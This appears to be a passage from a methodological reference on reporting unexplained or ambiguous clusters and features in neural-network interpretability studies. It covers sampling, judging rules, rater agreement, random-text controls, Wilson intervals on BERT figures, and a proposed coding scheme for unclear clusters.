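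## How to report clusters that nobody can explain

Researchers will be able to name some ambiguous clusters through steering and closer reading, but usually not all. The share left unnamed depends partly on how they count. The same judgements on the same clusters can give a headline figure of 13 percent or 6 percent, so a report has to state how the researchers counted.

### Which clusters went into the count

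Readers need to know how many clusters the method produced, how many of them someone judged, and how the researchers chose those to judge. Dalvi and colleagues report that their method produced 1,000 clusters for BERT and that people judged 279 of them, chosen at random.

A random draw matters because the clusters researchers notice are usually the clear ones. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, studied a small add-on that improves the reasoning of a Qwen model, and they call the features they display cherry-picked. Such examples work as illustrations, but readers can't use them to estimate how many features are clear. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, judged 30 randomly chosen features from each sparse autoencoder. For GPT-2 small, they also put the evidence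 for such random samples online, so anyone can repeat the judging.

Kissane and colleagues also state that their percentages exclude dead features, which did not activate on any of 100,000 inputs. This is reasonable, since a feature that never fires has no texts to read. A report should still give the number of dead features next to the percentage. If a quarter of an SAE's features were dead and people could interpret 80 percent of the rest, they could interpret only 60 percent of the whole SAE.

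The sample of 30 features per layer is small, so the reported confidence intervals are wide. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the raters could interpret 60 percent of the features, with a 95 percent interval from 40.6 to 77.3 percent. The figure for layer 3 was 77 percent, which lies inside that interval, so the samples are too small to establish which layer has a larger share of interpretable features. Across all twelve layers, the raters could interpret about 288 of 360 features, or 80 percent, with an interval of roughly 76 to 84 percent.

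Some papers call features interpretable based only on their activations, before any judge has examined them. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as interpretable if its activations exceed 15 and it has at least four active contexts, a rule taken from earlier work. By this rule, 5,319 of the 16,384 features in their SAE are interpretable, compared with 2,916 for a standard design. A feature that fires strongly on unrelated texts would also pass, so "strongly active" would be a more accurate name. The researchers had GPT-4o score 100 features drawn at random from those that passed, so the scores don't cover the two thirds of the SAE's features that failed the filter.

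Limits on cluster size need the same disclosure. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) groups the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that can read several layers at once, and covers only groups of 3 to 25 features. The lower limit exists because the test needs several members per group. The upper limit probably removes some catch-all groups. The paper states both limits and reports accuracy by group size, so readers can see whether the larger groups did worse.

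Reports should also give consistent sample sizes. Shafran and colleagues describe a sample of 250 regions from each of 12 fitted mixtures, "600 in total", but 12 × 250 is 3,000. If judges found no pattern in 2 percent of the regions, the margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points with 600 regions and 0.5 with 3,000.

When a clustering method leaves points unassigned, the report should also give the share of points left out. HDBSCAN left 77.1 percent of sentence vectors unassigned in the grid-world experiment with gpt-oss-20b. If the researchers had kept that clustering and named every cluster, the names would have covered less than a quarter of the sentences. Even when a method assigns every point, the report should give the ambiguous clusters' share of activations as well as their share of clusters, because clusters differ in size. Ambiguous clusters that make up 10 percent of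 all clusters could hold 2 percent of the activations or 40 percent.

### The rule for calling a cluster ambiguous

Researchers should fix the rule for deciding whether a cluster has a pattern before anyone looks at the clusters, because the choice of rule can reverse a verdict. Kissane and colleagues set a high bar, such as a clear pattern in all 20 of the most strongly activating texts and throughout a sample of weaker ones. Shafran and colleagues accepted a theme that held for a majority of 25 texts. If 80 percent of a cluster's texts share a property, the probability that 20 texts all have it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, while the probability that at least 13 of 25 have it is above 99.9 percent. The cluster would almost certainly fail the first rule and pass the second. A researcher who had already seen the results could pick the rule that gave the rate of explained clusters they preferred.

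The report should also give the number of clusters that received each answer, because an average can hide the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o scored 100 ScopeSAE features from 1, for no discernible pattern, to 5, for a clear pattern without exceptions, and the average was 4.44. With that average, as many as 14 features could have scored 1, if the other 86 all scored 5. It is also possible that none did. An average is adequate for comparing methods, as Zeng and colleagues do, but it doesn't show how many features lack a pattern.

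Shafran and colleagues say that their judges rarely chose "no pattern", but they don't give a count. They deserve credit for offering that answer, printing the instructions in full and disclosing that they left these cases out. They were asking whether regions were narrow or broad, and a few missing cases would hardly change that comparison. But a reader interested in ambiguous clusters needs the count, even if it is zero, because zero cases in 600 would make a true rate above about 0.5 percent unlikely.

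### Judges, agreement and controls

Judges who know which method produced a cluster may rate the method they favour more generously. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) guarded against this in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which compared a new type of SAE, the gated SAE, with the usual type. Raters saw the features in random order, with no indication of which SAE or layer they came from. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. All the raters wrote an explanation if they found one, and marked each feature as interpretable, uninterpretable or maybe interpretable.

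The researchers acknowledge that, because of a debugging problem, raters judged the features from Gemma's attention modules separately and so knew where those features came from. The raters still didn't know which type of SAE had produced each feature, so this probably did little harm to the comparison.

The researchers scored "yes" as 2, "maybe" as 1 and "no" as 0. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 0.26, and the researchers concluded only that the two types were comparable. Five "yes" and five "no" answers have the same average as ten "maybe" answers, but the researchers also published a table of the answers, which shows the difference. On Pythia, five raters each judged 30 features and no feature had more than one rater, so the study can't show how often two raters would have agreed.

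It is best to report agreement as both a percentage and kappa, because either can mislead on its own. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted SAE features into categories and agreed on 84.2 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.79. The BERT annotators agreed more often (91.7 percent), but their kappa was only 0.61, because they would be expected to agree 79 percent of the time by chance, compared with about 25 percent for the experts.

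The two experts also saw categories GPT-4o suggested. These suggestions save time but make agreement harder to interpret, since two people who follow the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong. A small sample judged without suggestions would show how much the agreement depends on them.

When the judge is a language model, the report should name the model and print its instructions. Van der Ben and colleagues do both, so readers can see that one prompt is oddly worded. The judge has to decide which texts have a given feature, but the instructions are to answer 1 if the sentence is "correctly labeled" and 0 if the tokens are "mislabeled". That wording fits their fuzzing test, where the judge checks marked tokens, better than this test, where no tokens are marked. Nobody knows whether it changed any scores.

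A report also needs controls, because analysis methods can find patterns that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from brain research. Neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations, and some brain regions seemed to respond because the standard analysis produced false positives. Several interpretability methods likewise give plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against an explicit alternative.

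For ambiguous clusters, the simplest alternative is a set of random texts put through the same judging, as in the PRISM controls. Researchers can use the rate at which judges find patterns in these texts to correct the reported number of patternless clusters. In the 2021 study of BERT's neurons, judges found patterns in 14 percent of random sets of sentences. If the annotators of the BERT clusters had also named 14 percent of the patternless clusters, their 36 rejections would be 86 percent of the true number, which would be about 42 (36/0.86), or 15 percent of the sample. If they had named half of the patternless clusters, the true number would be 72, or 26 percent. Both estimates assume that annotators never rejected a cluster with a clear pattern. The 14 percent comes from other judges and another task, so researchers should measure the rate for their own.

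### A sample report from the BERT figures

The headline for BERT should read: "Annotators found no pattern in 36 of 279 clusters drawn at random from 1,000 (12.9 percent; 95 percent interval 9.5 to 17.3 percent)." Wilson's formula gives the interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 36/279 = 0.1290, n is 279, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The formula becomes (0.1290 + 0.0069 ± 0.0399)/1.0138, which gives an interval from 0.095 to 0.173.

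This interval treats the 279 clusters as a sample from an unlimited supply. The annotators judged more than a quarter of the 1,000 clusters, so the interval for the share among those 1,000 is narrower, about 9.9 to 16.6 percent. Neither interval accounts for disagreement between annotators.

The rest of the report fits in a table.

| Item | Entry for BERT |
|---|---|
| Data | about 210,000 words from 5 million in news text, without grammatical words, words that occurred once, or words that occurred more than 10 times |
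| Clusters | 1,000 from Ward clustering of the final layer |
| Sample | 279, drawn at random |
| Rule | "meaningful" if the words are alike in meaning, grammar or form |
| Answers | yes 243; no 36; can't judge 0 after consolidation |
| Judges | three annotators, who saw word clouds and sentences |
| Agreement | 91.7 percent with the consolidated label, kappa 0.61 |
| Controls | no patternless sets in the annotation task |
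| Unassigned points | none, because Ward clustering places every word |
| Stability | no reruns reported for these clusters |
| Examples | ten of the 36, drawn at random, with sentences |

The first row shows that the clustered words make up about 4 percent of the text and are all fairly rare, so the headline figure of 12.9 percent doesn't describe how BERT groups common words. The ten random examples recommended in the last row would let readers see whether the 36 unexplained clusters were mostly obscure vocabulary, mixtures or true jumbles.

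The BERT study has no separate figures for "can't judge" or for unstable clusters, so these counts are invented. Suppose annotators answered "no" for 24 of the 36 clusters and "can't judge" for 12. Suppose also that reruns failed to reproduce 18 of the 243 named clusters, 10 of the 24 "no" clusters and 4 of the 12 "can't judge" clusters.

| Clusters in the total (invented counts) | Unclear | Total | Rate |
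|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 279 | 12.9% |
| Without "can't judge" | 24 | 267 | 9.0% |
| Without unstable clusters | 22 | 247 | 8.9% |
| Without either | 14 | 239 | 5.9% |

Each row is defensible, because a cluster that vanishes on a rerun may not be worth explaining, and an annotator who answers "can't judge" hasn't found that the pattern is missing. But a reader who saw only "5.9 percent" would think that annotators had understood 94 percent of what the method produced, when they had understood 87 percent. Reports should therefore give the rate for all clusters first, then any narrower rate and the number of clusters removed to get it.

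### Separate codes for unclear clusters

A single "uninterpretable" category groups together clusters that need different follow-up. The codes below are this reference's own synthesis of the practices and problems described so far, and nobody has tested them as a set. Each unclear cluster gets the first code on the list that applies. The thresholds are starting points and should be finalised before judging begins.

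| Code | When it applies | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | fewer than 20 distinct texts, or judges lack the knowledge to decide | collect more texts or ask a specialist |
| Unstable | no close match in at least half of ten reruns | set aside, but keep in the total |
| Mixed | the members split into two or more groups that judges can name | report the groups and test the cause |
| Coherent but unnamed | judges can't name it but can pick out its members | look at the model's output and at neighbouring clusters |
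| No pattern found | none of the above | report as it stands |

The researcher should also check the named clusters for too few examples and for instability. Otherwise the standard is stricter for the unclear clusters, and the named ones seem more reliable than they are. The researcher can use a statistic from a single run, such as Rumbelow's D, to decide which clusters to doubt, but the code depends on reruns.

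"Coherent but unnamed" needs a test that doesn't rely on a label, and the one in the crosscoder study would suit. A judge sees up to five members of a group, then picks which of five new candidates belongs to it. The other four come from other groups, so guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. That study used written explanations of features, but texts would work the same way. With 20 trials per cluster, a guessing judge would average 4 correct answers and get 9 or more only about 1 percent of the time. With a pass mark of 9, fewer than one of 36 patternless clusters should pass by luck on average.

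The wrong candidates should come from the nearest other clusters. Judges who pass the test can recognise a pattern they can't describe, but the model may not use that pattern.

With the invented counts, 12 of the 36 unclear clusters would have too few examples and 10 would be unstable. If 6 of the other 14 were mixed and 2 were coherent but unnamed, the remaining 6, or 2.2 percent of the 279, would show no pattern after every check. That figure is useful alongside the 12.9 percent but shouldn't replace it.

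Some published instructions make it impossible to recover these codes. In the study with the two experts, a feature that fitted several categories went into the dominant one, and only features without a well-supported interpretation became "Uncategorized", so a feature with two meanings would count as clear. Zeng and colleagues have a category for features triggered by punctuation, numbers, word fragments "or noise", which puts features with easily named patterns together with features that have none. GPT-4o put 23 percent of a sample in this category and human annotators 19 percent, but neither figure shows how much was noise.

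### Why "polysemantic" and "distributed" are not codes

"Polysemantic" and "distributed" name possible causes of an unclear cluster. A judge who finds no pattern in a list of texts hasn't observed either cause, and faults in the clustering or the judging could produce the same result.

Ward and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to explain each feature and then grade its own explanation. A grade of 0 meant the feature was specific and clear, 1 meant it was broad or noisy but all its examples still fitted, and 2 meant it "appears polysemantic", with examples that did not clearly fit the explanation. Of the SAE features, 62 percent received 0 and 22 percent received 1, which leaves about 16 percent for grade 2.

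Some of that 16 percent may well have several meanings. But an explanation could also fail because the pattern needed more than the ten words the model was allowed, or because the model chose a poor explanation for a feature with one meaning. Ward and colleagues say that automatic labelling often misses a feature's true role. They were comparing types of feature with the same prompt, and a rough grade is useful for that. As a count of polysemantic features, the 16 percent would be unreliable. It could be too high for the reasons above, or too low because a feature with a rare second meaning could receive a 0.

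A report can put the observation and the explanation in separate columns. The observation column would contain a code such as "mixed", and the explanation column would stay empty until someone had tested a cause. The explanation could then be "polysemantic neuron" if different upstream neurons drive separate groups of the texts, or "distributed representation" if the members share a combination of features that random groups from the same layer do not. Most entries in that column would remain empty, which accurately reflects how little researchers know about the causes.

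### The case for labelling every cluster

Many labelling prompts require a description for every cluster, for good reasons. An index of thousands of clusters is easier to search if every entry has a description, and even a vague one may lead somebody to the right place. Automatic scoring also needs a description to test. A labeller that may decline could raise its average score by skipping the hard cases. If eight clusters score 0.8 and two score 0.5, the average is 0.74, but declining the two weak ones raises it to 0.80.

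Giving declined clusters the score of a useless description solves the scoring problem. If chance is 0.5, each declined cluster scores 0.5, and the average in the example stays at 0.74. Declining doesn't raise the labeller's average, and the report can still show how often it declined.

A searchable index doesn't need a label for every feature. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) prompts a model to label each SAE feature using the texts that activate it and the words it makes more or less likely. The model rates its confidence and answers "Uninterpretable" only if both kinds of evidence are incoherent, so a feature with puzzling inputs but a clear effect on the output can still get a name. Using two kinds of evidence also makes it more likely that a patternless feature gets a name by chance. If each kind independently looked coherent for 5 percent of patternless features, about 10 percent of them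 would get a name. Running the prompt on random features would measure the actual rate.

A forced label also influences the people who check it. In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed automatic explanations of features and marked each "Well-Explained" or "Need Revision". One expert found no concept in the texts for feature 582. The expert borrowed a label that several automatic explainers had agreed on, "careful examination of records", but then reread the texts, found several mismatches and rejected it.

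Another expert did the opposite with feature 10361. This expert first rejected the agreed label, "missing", because few examples matched, but accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The expert may have overlooked a real pattern at first, or the label may have shaped what the expert saw. The researchers describe such reversals as an anchoring effect. Judges should write down their own answer before they see a label, and the report should give the number who changed it afterwards.

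The same study shows that a correct label may still be inadequate. Explanations such as "references to 'state'" were accurate for each of two features, and experts noticed the problem only when they compared the features side by side. A report that includes a random example should therefore also include its nearest neighbour.

Statisticians who sort people or objects into unobserved groups, called latent classes, call a related mistake the naming fallacy. It is the assumption that a group is real, or that its name fits, because someone has named it. The codes above don't cover named clusters. For these, the report should treat each name as a hypothesis and include the evidence that would let someone else propose a different one.

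*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how the fallacy arises with automatic labels. A cluster can form because its tags happen to share wording. A language model can then give it a confident name, and a second model given the same evidence can approve that name, even though no person would recognise the concept. The researchers therefore check whether people can recover a meaningful name from the evidence alone, and whether the automatic label is at least as good as names people write independently.

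Their evidence for a concept c includes the lift of each word w:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

Lift compares how common a word is in a cluster with how common it is overall. If "percent" makes up 6 percent of a cluster's words and 0.2 percent of all words, its lift is 30. A word as common inside the cluster as outside it has a lift of 1, which is why a label such as "words from news reports" fails. Rare words need a minimum count because, in a BERT cluster of 210 words out of 210,000, a word whose only occurrence was in the cluster would have a lift of 1,000.

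Clusters labelled "miscellaneous", "general text" or "various topics" should go into the report as unclear, with one of the codes.
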